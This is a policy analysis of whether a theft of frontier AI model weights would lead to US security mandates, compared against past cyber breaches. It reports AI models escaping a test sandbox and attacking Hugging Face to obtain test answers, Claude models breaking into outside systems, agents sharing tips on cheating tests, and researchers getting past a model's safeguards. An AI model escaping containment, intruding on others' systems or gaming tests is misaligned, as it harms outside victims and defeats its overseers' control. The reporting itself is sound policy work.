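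In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, disclosed a much larger theft. Hackers whom US officials linked to China had taken the personnel files of 4.2 million people and the background-check records of 21.5 million, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. The White House gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws and tighten login security. In December Congress required agencies to encrypt sensitive data and use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. The same law only encouraged private companies to share information about threats. The government could bind its own agencies quickly because they already answered to the president and had login standards dating from 2004. The theft also led the personnel office to lose its background-check work to the Defense Department.

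Equifax announced in September 2017 that hackers had stolen data on what turned out to be about 147 million people. The hackers had got in through a known flaw in its web software about two months after a fix came out, and the flaw stayed open until late July. Two Democratic senators proposed letting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervise credit bureaus and fine them for breaches, but Congress never passed the bill. Congress instead made credit freezes free, which helps people after their data is stolen but doesn't prevent breaches. A 2019 settlement required Equifax to run a proper security programme but did not bind its competitors.

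New York State did more. In June 2018, nine months after Equifax announced its breach, the state's financial regulator extended its existing cybersecurity rule for banks and insurers to credit bureaus. The rule was already written, and the regulator had only a few large companies to add. In 2021, the FTC added specific requirements, such as encryption, to its own rule for non-bank financial companies, but it had begun reviewing that rule before the breach. Equifax is therefore a partial exception among the six cases, since a state rule followed fairly quickly and a federal one slowly.

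### A condition for federal suppliers after SolarWinds

In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had downloaded the updates. The hackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, broke further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

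President Biden responded with Executive Order 14028, signed in May 2021, five days after Colonial Pipeline discovered ransomware on its systems. The president had no general power to tell companies how to write software, so the order relied on the government's position as a customer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes what followed. NIST, the federal standards institute, published secure development practices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then told agencies to have their suppliers state that they followed those practices, and CISA drew up a common form for the statements.

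OMB issued its memo in September 2022, but the White House didn't approve the form until March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. By then more than three years had passed since the discovery. Less than two years later, on 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Vought (2026), cancelled the requirement as "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Agencies may still use the form and ask suppliers for a list of the components in their software, but they no longer have to do either.

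The burden was probably smaller than Vought suggested. SAFECode, a software industry group, had its own complaints about the requirement, but its executive director, Lipner, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that "we didn't find the attestation especially burdensome". The requirement's legal form mattered more, because a budget director had created it by memo and a later one could remove it with a two-page memo. Repealing a regulation would have taken longer, but the Trump administration had already dropped a Biden directive to write the attestation form into the federal purchasing regulations, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes.

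### Change Healthcare and the postponed health rule

Change Healthcare handles insurance claims for a large part of the US health system. When ransomware shut it down in February 2024, pharmacies could not check patients' coverage and hospitals went weeks without normal payments. The hackers stole data on about 190 million people. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the hackers had entered through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication.

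This breach met the first three conditions. The harm was obvious, the security failure was basic, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) already enforced a security rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance law that also governs medical privacy. HHS had published voluntary cybersecurity goals for hospitals a month before the attack. It formally proposed a stricter rule on 6 January 2025, two weeks before the change of administration. The rule would require multi-factor authentication, wider use of encryption and detailed recovery plans, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*.

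HHS has not finished the rule. Its 2026 regulatory agenda moved the projected date from May 2026 to July 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that the rule's status changed from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". If HHS keeps to the new date, the rule will arrive almost three and a half years after the attack. Health companies are still bound by the older security rule, which predates the breach.

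Long delays are normal for these rules. HHS took until January 2013 to finish changes that Congress had ordered in 2009, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The rules' broad scope is a large part of the reason. The proposed rule covers hundreds of thousands of organisations, from insurers to small clinics, and HHS estimated that it would cost them about $9 billion in the first year. The department received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

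### Salt Typhoon and a ruling that lasted ten months

In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that there were at least nine victims, including Verizon and AT&T, and that the access lasted years. The hackers obtained records showing whom people had called, when and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and text messages. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance.

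The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, responded on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. Without asking for public comment, it issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what an existing law means. The law was CALEA, a 1994 statute that requires carriers to keep their networks capable of carrying out lawful wiretaps. One section tells carriers to ensure that any interception within their "switching premises" is legally authorised. The FCC reasoned that carriers therefore also had to keep hackers out, and that they were unlikely to manage this without basic measures such as replacing default passwords and using multi-factor authentication. The ruling took effect immediately. A companion proposal would also have required written risk plans and an annual certification.

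Under a new majority, the commission voted 2–1 on 20 November 2025 to withdraw both. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC concluded that CALEA let it enforce only rules it had formally adopted and left enforcement of the statute itself to the courts. It also found that "switching premises" did not mean a carrier's whole network, and that interception meant capturing messages in transit, whereas the required measures also protected stored data.

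Those legal objections were serious, and a court might well have accepted them. The commission's practical argument was weaker. The commission said a broad security duty would do little to stop a sophisticated state operation like Salt Typhoon, yet it also acknowledged that the hackers had exploited publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses". After a weight theft, a developer could make the same argument about the thief's sophistication, and it would need the same scrutiny.

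In place of the ruling, the FCC relied on carriers' promises to patch faster, tighten access and share more information. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), issued with two other trade groups, welcomed the decision. Commissioner Gomez, who dissented, replied in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hack had shown how few incentives companies had to fix such weaknesses. The new majority still made cybersecurity plans mandatory for operators of undersea cables, after a normal comment period and under its clearer power over their licences.

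Congress has not imposed binding rules either. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill for voluntary best practices and optional certification. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 18 November while Democrats boycotted the meeting for unrelated reasons (Johnson, 2026, *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills*). Democrats take over the committee in January, so even this voluntary scheme may not become law.

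### Stretching an old water law

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tried a similar reinterpretation two years before the FCC. In a memo on 3 March 2023, it told states that existing rules required them to check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, their regular inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had skipped the required public process and ignored Congress's decision to place cybersecurity duties only on larger systems (Regulatory Oversight, *EPA Withdraws Cybersecurity Rule for Public Water Systems*, 2023). A federal appeals court suspended the memo on 12 July. The EPA withdrew it on 11 October, before the court ruled on the merits, but urged states to carry out the same checks voluntarily (Fox, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, 2023).

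The remaining duties are light. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their computers, prepare emergency plans, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) cites a 2024 EPA notice that over 70% of the systems the agency had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of these requirements.

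In July 2026, cyberattacks hit water systems in at least seven states. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that two Senate Democrats introduced a bill on 10 August for binding standards, which Republicans and the industry had long opposed. The *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) states that the EPA "lacks the necessary authorities" to protect the sector. The main industry association, AWWA, prefers a competing bill for an industry-led standards body. Several proposals exist, but no agency has clear power to impose any of them. Any broad rule would also have to deal with nearly 144,000 separate water systems.

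### How well the conditions explain the results

| Case | Visible harm | Weak security blamed | Agency with power | Draft ready | Few firms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | None |
| Personnel office, 2015 | Partly | Yes | Yes, over agencies | Yes | Yes | Duties for federal agencies |
| Equifax, 2017 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in New York | Yes | State rule in nine months |
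| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | Partly | Only as a customer | Partly | No | Supplier requirement, cancelled in 2026 |
| Water memo, 2023 | No | Yes | Disputed | Partly | No | Suspended after four months |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Proposed rule, postponed |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | No | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Ruling, withdrawn after ten months |

These ratings are judgements made after the outcomes were known, and seven cases are too few to isolate the effect of each condition. But the two cases with the fastest lasting results, the personnel office and Equifax, met the last three conditions and only partly met the first. Change Healthcare had by far the most visible harm but has produced only a proposal. This fits Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes, in which preparation mattered more than damage.

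Visible harm must still matter somewhat. The TSA already had its emergency power and a list of critical pipelines when Chinese hackers broke into gas pipeline networks, but it used that power only years later, after drivers ran out of petrol. Public alarm seems to make officials use a power they already have. The other conditions then affect how fast they can write a rule and whether it survives.

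Kingdon's third stream, politics, also belongs on the list. The supplier requirement and the FCC ruling both ended after the presidency changed hands, and the health rule has stalled since then. But the TSA's pipeline directives survived the same change. Congress had given the TSA an explicit emergency power, whereas the FCC had relied on a contested reading of an old law. A new administration can more easily abandon a rule when opponents have a good legal argument against it, especially if the affected companies are asking for the rule to be dropped.

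### Whether silent espionage can produce a mandate

US officials attributed all of the six breaches except Change Healthcare to foreign states. In those five, hackers mostly copied information and left the victims' services running. Such thefts fit Birkland's definition poorly, because they can go on for months or years and governments often learn of them before the public does. Salt Typhoon's reported targets included the incoming president and vice-president, but regulators in their administration still withdrew the security ruling.

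The rules for defence contractors are the best counterexample. In 2009 newspapers reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter. The Defense Department proposed security requirements for contractors' unclassified networks in 2011 and finalized them in November 2013. In August 2015, two months after the personnel office disclosed its breach, the department expanded them through an interim rule that took effect immediately, before public comment. It partly justified the urgency by citing recent high-profile breaches of federal information. Contractors had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and, by the end of 2017, meet a NIST standard with about 110 requirements.

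These were purchasing conditions, but they are close to mandatory for a firm that depends on defence contracts. Enforcement took much longer. At first, contractors vouched for their own compliance. After Chinese hackers stole plans for undersea weapons from a navy contractor in 2018, the department began designing a certification scheme, which it started writing into new contracts in November 2025.

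Few members of the public noticed any harm from these thefts. The Defense Department did, because the stolen files described its own weapons, and its control of the contracts gave it the power to act. The first condition is therefore too narrow, because harm can also lead to a rule if it is obvious to an agency with that power.

Suspected theft of nuclear secrets led to an even faster response. In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported suspicions that China had obtained the design of an advanced American warhead from the Los Alamos laboratory in the 1980s. Investigators never established that the design had come from Los Alamos, but the energy secretary temporarily shut down classified computers at three weapons laboratories in April, and by October Congress had created a new agency to run the nuclear weapons programme. The government owned the laboratories, which made them easier to control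 than private AI companies. But officials also understood what a foreign state could do with a warhead design, so they acted even though no damage was visible. The theft of a model's weights could have a similar effect if officials already regarded the model as a weapon.

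## Which AI security incident would create pressure for a mandate

No foreign state or criminal gang is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading AI model, so there is no precedent for how Washington would react. But since 2023 AI developers have had a leak of weights, a break-in, an insider theft, mass copying through fake accounts, and an intrusion by models that their own developer was testing. The US government did not order developers to guard their weights better after any of these incidents, and when it did act, it mostly pursued the thieves.

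### A leak and two break-ins

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, published by Senator Hawley's office (2023), they criticised the release's "seemingly minimal protections" and asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead.

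In their letter, the senators blamed Meta and showed little interest in the leaker. They led the Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, but the letter had no legal force. Shortly afterwards, VentureBeat reported that Meta was working to make the next version commercially available. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, which made the earlier leak look more like an early release than a theft.

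A break-in at OpenAI the same year drew even less reaction, because almost nobody knew about it. A hacker got into an internal employee forum and took details about the design of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The company did not alert the FBI, and Fortune (2024) reported that the hacker was not thought to have links to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the break-in on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after staff learned of it.

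OpenAI's reason for staying silent matters for weight theft because most American breach-notification laws protect personal data, and model weights are not customer records. A company that lost its most valuable asset could have to notify fewer people than a shop that lost a file of email addresses.

When outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026, the public found out much sooner, but only because the outsiders talked. Members of a private Discord chat gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that only about 40 organisations would get the model (Tech Brew, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the access two weeks later. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI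 training data. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of the access, which suggests that it had not spotted the intruders itself.

David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, reasoned that if a random Discord group could get access to Mythos, China already had it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). That is a guess, and using a hosted model is far from copying its weights. No agency publicly ordered Anthropic to tighten its security. The binding order the company received in June dealt with foreign nationals' use of its models.

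### Action against the thieves

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022. Over about a year he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include model weights. While still employed by Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to the indictment, Google did not notice suspicious uploads until December 2023, 19 months after the first.

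Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him on 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven economic espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the seven trade-secret theft counts stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

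Ding was a feeble thief but still copied files at Google for a year. Officials treated Google as a victim that had cooperated with the investigation, and did not ask what the theft meant for security at every AI developer. They then sanctioned five Chinese entities on 19 October 2026. One was Ding's company and the other four belonged to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in any of them. The penalty came from an existing law, signed in January 2023, that requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or profit from significant thefts of US trade secrets.

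Distillation brought a faster response. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. On 23 April the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed a memo accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" copying. It said the government would share intelligence with developers, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold the copiers accountable. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called this the first major US response to the companies' complaints, though the memo was not binding on anyone outside the government. In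 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA issued a joint warning about six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Congress also focused on the copiers. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department 180 days to identify the copiers, then require it to publish their names. The Commerce Department would decide whether to put them on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names, and the president could freeze their assets. American developers would get a confidential channel for sharing information and a report on best practices,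 but they would not have to use either.

That version might not cover weight theft. Its opening section lists model weights among the things that foreign adversaries acquire, but its definition of a "model extraction attack" is based on "querying" a model, meaning sending it questions. A hacker who copies the weights from a server does not need to query the model. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), by contrast, considers the definition too broad, because almost any breach of a developer's terms of service could count as an attack.

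Punishing the copiers makes some sense for distillation. Anthropic bans fraudulent accounts, but new ones replace them within hours, and it can't stop selling access altogether. Just Security's article therefore argues that company defences can only limit the damage and that only the government can penalise copying. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls for the government to go further and connect the problem to China's access to advanced chips. The argument is weaker for weights, because a developer has many more ways to protect a file that no customer needs to see. After a weight theft, though, the developer would have good reason to argue for punishing the thief, and officials would have the sanctions ready.

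### The Hugging Face intrusion and the reporting gap

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal data and credentials. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. During an internal test of their hacking ability, they had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

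One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but nobody escalated it, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office. Anthropic later searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems, CFO Dive reported. Both companies learned late about intrusions that started in their own test environments, where someone should have been watching the models closely. A skilled thief hiding in ordinary network traffic would be harder to find.

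The political reaction was loud but had no legal force. On 10 August House Democrats sent letters to the two companies, with 51 signatures between them, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. The letter to Anthropic called for hearings and federal guardrails. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that the Trump administration said very little in public about the incidents. The president complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". The most concrete restrictions came from OpenAI, which quarantined the internal model at the centre of the incident and put its largest planned training run on hold.

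OpenAI may not have been legally required to report the Hugging Face incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the incident also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face incident met every part of that test.

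The gap is wider for stolen weights. California's law counts the unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovered a theft could keep it from the state until somebody got hurt. Arnold and Llerena recommend making model theft reportable even when it has caused no harm. The case for that is strong, because the damage may come months after the theft, when investigators may have no way to connect the two.

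| Incident | Time until the public knew | Main response in Washington | Target of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Days | Letter from two senators | The developer |
| OpenAI break-in, 2023 | More than a year | None known | Nobody |
| Ding's thefts, from May 2022 | 22 months | Prosecution, then sanctions | The thief and his backers |
| Access to Mythos, April 2026 | Two weeks | No public order on security | Nobody |
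| Distillation, disclosed February 2026 | Unclear | Memo, advisory, proposed sanctions | The copiers |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Days | Letters from House Democrats | The developers |

Politicians blamed developers when there was no foreign culprit, as when Meta distributed LLaMA's weights itself and when OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. When an incident was traced to China, officials focused on China. If they react the same way to a Chinese theft of weights, there is a good chance they will see the developer mainly as a victim.

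### Who would notice a theft, and who would have to say so

Victims of hacking often learn about it from somebody else. Outsiders alerted the victim in 57% of the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024. If a model's weights were stolen, the outsider might be an intelligence agency, a cloud provider that sees strange traffic, or a security researcher who finds them for sale.

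A model built from stolen weights could reveal the theft by behaving too much like the original, but a distilled model also resembles the one it copied. If a Chinese developer released a system that answered questions just like Claude, most people would first suspect that it had distilled Claude through fake accounts. Proving that the weights were stolen would probably require access to the suspect model's weights or evidence from inside the developer's network.

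A developer that discovered a theft would have reasons to keep quiet, since customers might leave, investors might sue, and investigators might want the thief to believe that nobody had noticed. But a listed US company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it could hardly argue that the theft of its best model was immaterial. This rule would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic if they went public, and both announced in June 2026 that they had filed confidentially to do so.

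The rule allows for delay in two ways. The four days start only when the company reaches its decision, which it may not unreasonably put off. The attorney general can also postpone disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety, a plausible finding if a foreign state has just obtained a powerful hacking tool. Going public would therefore make it harder, but not impossible, to repeat a silence as long as OpenAI's in 2023.

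### Five imagined thefts

Past breaches suggest that a binding rule is most likely when the public sees harm, investigators blame weak security, an agency has the power to act, a draft exists and the rule would cover few firms. The last three conditions barely depend on who the thief is. The government's legal powers are the same in every case, RAND's security levels and the companies' own policies could serve as a rough draft, and only a handful of firms develop frontier models. The five thefts below therefore differ mainly in what the public would see and whom it would blame. The ratings in the last column are judgements.

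| Theft | First to know | When the public would learn | Likely blame | Pressure for a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state copies the weights and keeps quiet | Perhaps nobody | Years later, or never | The foreign state | Low |
| An insider sells them | The developer or the FBI | On arrest, months or years later | The insider and the buyer | Low to moderate |
| Criminals publish them | Everyone at once | Within hours | The developer | Moderate to high |
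| Someone uses a stolen model to shut down a public service | The public sees the shutdown, investigators may find the cause | At once for the shutdown, much later for the theft | The service's operator, then the developer | High, if investigators prove the link |
| Intelligence agencies find a theft and classify it | A few officials | When somebody leaks it | The developer, inside government | Moderate, but hidden |

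**A state copies the weights and keeps quiet.** Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model and runs it on its own computers to look for flaws in American software. The developer's systems keep working normally. The service has no reason to publish or sell the model, and it can attribute any sudden improvement in its hacking to its own staff. If the developer finds traces of the theft a year later, it will have released better models and can describe the stolen one as outdated. A theft like this could do more lasting damage than any of the others and still put almost no pressure on the government to impose a mandate.

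**An insider sells the weights.** The Ding case shows how this would probably unfold. The company notices something odd, the FBI investigates quietly, and the public first hears about the theft when prosecutors announce charges. By then there is someone to blame, and the courts are dealing with him. Prosecutors also depend on the developer for evidence and witnesses, so they have little reason to embarrass it.

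Insider leaks have led to security rules before, but in those cases the government controlled the secrets. After the soldier Chelsea Manning leaked military and diplomatic files in 2010, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect insider threats. In 2016, the Defense Department extended that requirement to contractors with security clearances. An AI developer might face similar rules if an employee walked out with the weights, because the public would understand that failure without a technical explanation.

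**Criminals publish the weights.** If a gang demanded a ransom and posted the weights after the developer refused, the public and the government would find out on the same day. That fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than any quiet theft. Nobody could undo the release, and journalists would immediately ask how the gang had got in. Politicians would have no foreign government to accuse, so they would probably blame the developer, as they did with Meta.

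The LLaMA leak led only to a letter from senators, who worried about spam, fraud and offensive text. LLaMA was a research model that Meta had given to many people. The theft of a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its skill at hacking would cause far more alarm. However, few people would have the chips to run it, so several weeks might pass without any obvious disaster, and Anthropic might be able to point to free models of similar ability.

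**Someone uses a stolen model to shut down a public service.** Suppose attackers use stolen weights to plan and run a ransomware attack that closes hospitals in several states. The harm would be as visible as the fuel shortage of 2021. But the public would notice the closed hospitals rather than the stolen weights, and would first ask why the hospitals' defences had failed. Congress and the regulators might then impose new duties on hospitals.

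Investigators might never connect an attack to the stolen model. When someone misuses a hosted model, the developer has records of the requests, but it has none when a thief runs the model on his own machines. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of an attacker's actions but could not tell which model had carried them out until OpenAI came forward, which thieves would not do. To prove the link, investigators would need a seized server, an informer, or an earlier public report that the model was missing. If they proved it, this theft would meet all the conditions that depend on the incident, and it would put more pressure on the government than the other four.

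**Intelligence agencies find a theft and classify it.** Suppose American spies see a copy of the weights inside a foreign government's network. Announcing it would reveal how they knew, so they would tell only the White House, a few members of Congress and perhaps some cleared employees at the developer. There would be no public anger, but an emergency order might not require it, because the people who knew would include those who can issue one. The order could also stay partly secret. In 2021 the TSA withheld the text of its second pipeline directive from the public as sensitive security information.

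The suspected theft of warhead secrets from Los Alamos is a partial test of whether a theft must become public before the government acts. In February 1998, more than a year before newspapers reported the suspicions, President Clinton signed a directive to strengthen counterintelligence at the nuclear laboratories. Officials carried it out slowly, and the drastic measures of 1999 came only after the story broke. The government was willing to issue an order to laboratories it owned while the suspicions were still secret, but it only acted urgently because of the publicity.

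### The case that theft alone would be enough

The best reason to expect a mandate without visible harm is that some officials already think of leading models as weapons. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems during a test (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that "this tool broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official gave a milder account, in which the model identified certain flaws within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. Either version would frighten officials who learned that China now had the same model, because they had already seen it find weaknesses in their own networks.

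Rivalry with China also unites politicians who agree on little else about AI. The House committee approved the model theft bill with no votes against it, while broader AI safety bills have stalled. A mandate would also be easier to impose because there are so few American frontier developers that officials could call them all into a single meeting. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows that this administration, despite its dislike of regulation, will quickly impose a binding order on a developer when it sees a threat to national security.

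Sanctions would also look inadequate sooner than they did for distillation. They can discourage another theft, but they can't recover the weights, and a foreign intelligence service has little to fear from an American investment ban. If the thief could come back for the next model, officials would have to consider the developer's security. Some of the industry might welcome that, since Anthropic already argues for stricter security at all AI developers.

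Rivalry with China can also justify leaving developers alone, because stronger security would slow the building of new models. A developer that had just lost its best model to China could tell the White House that it should respond by building a better one quickly, and that new rules would give China a second advantage. A president who accuses Congress of regulating the industry "out of business" might agree. Whether theft alone would be enough to bring about a mandate therefore depends heavily on whether the White House is more afraid of losing the next model as well or of falling behind while protecting it.

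### The case that people must see harm

The record since 2023 suggests that officials wait for visible harm before acting. Hackers, insiders and copiers took valuable things from AI developers, and none of these incidents led to a binding security rule. The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest evidence because it had a real victim, admissions of fault and wide coverage, yet the administration hardly commented. State laws on AI incidents also mostly define a reportable event by the harm it does to people. Lawmakers who would not require a one-page report about a harmless theft seem unlikely to require expensive protection because of one.

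AI safety researchers have argued for years about "warning shots", incidents alarming enough to reveal a danger but small enough to leave time to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* drew on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke drift into a room where people were filling in forms. 75% of people sitting alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

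Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm both alerts people to a fire and lets everyone know that everyone else has heard, so nobody looks foolish by getting up. He expected no event to do the same for advanced AI. A quiet weight theft resembles smoke without an alarm, because each official might worry privately, see that nobody else was acting, and wait. A hospital shutdown would be closer to an alarm, because officials would know that everyone else had heard about it too.

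Joseph Carlsmith was somewhat more hopeful in his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He expected early failures to attract attention and resources, but warned that recognising a problem is different from solving it. In a 2024 essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, doubted that a developer would stop using its own AI after catching it trying to escape. He argued that colleagues could dismiss one incident as a fluke and that competitors would carry on.

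OpenAI reacted more strongly in July 2026 than Shlegeris's argument would suggest, holding back a major training run, but this was one company's choice. By September OpenAI was rolling out a new model, Astra, and Fortune (2026) was reporting another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki site to exchange tips on cheating in tests. The repeated incidents led to more questions about what developers disclose, but there was still no federal rule.

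These writers were mainly concerned with AI systems that misbehave. The case for a mandate is easier to make after a weight theft, because it doesn't depend on whether a model "meant" to escape, which experts can debate endlessly. Governments also have centuries of practice in dealing with spies.

Nothing taken from a developer so far was as valuable as the weights of a leading model, so a larger loss could still lead to a mandate even though smaller ones did not. Officials' choice of targets is better evidence of how they would respond. Even when they were alarmed and united, as they were about distillation, they wrote measures against foreign companies and left security to the developers. If China stole a model's weights and caused no visible damage, the most likely results are therefore charges, sanctions and new promises from developers. A binding security order is possible but less likely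 than not.

A model theft that did not produce a mandate by itself could still lead to one if a damaging attack followed. Suppose a developer admits in spring that someone has stolen its best model, and the government responds only with sanctions. If a cyberattack then shuts down hospitals in the autumn, reporters will ask on the first day whether the stolen model was involved, and investigators will know what to look for. The public will already know which developer's security failed, and agencies will have had several months to draft requirements.

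## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On Thursday 11 June 2026, the head of Amazon told the US Treasury secretary that his researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest public model. By Friday night, Anthropic had switched the model off for all customers worldwide to comply with a Commerce Department order. The order is the closest the US government has come to the kind of emergency action that might follow a weight theft. However, the warning concerned misuse of a model on Anthropic's own servers, and no theft of weights had come to light.

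### From a warning to a shutdown

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That week Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable, the public version with the extra classifiers. Amazon's researchers found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

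Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that a person familiar with Amazon's side told Politico the administration had asked the company for feedback.

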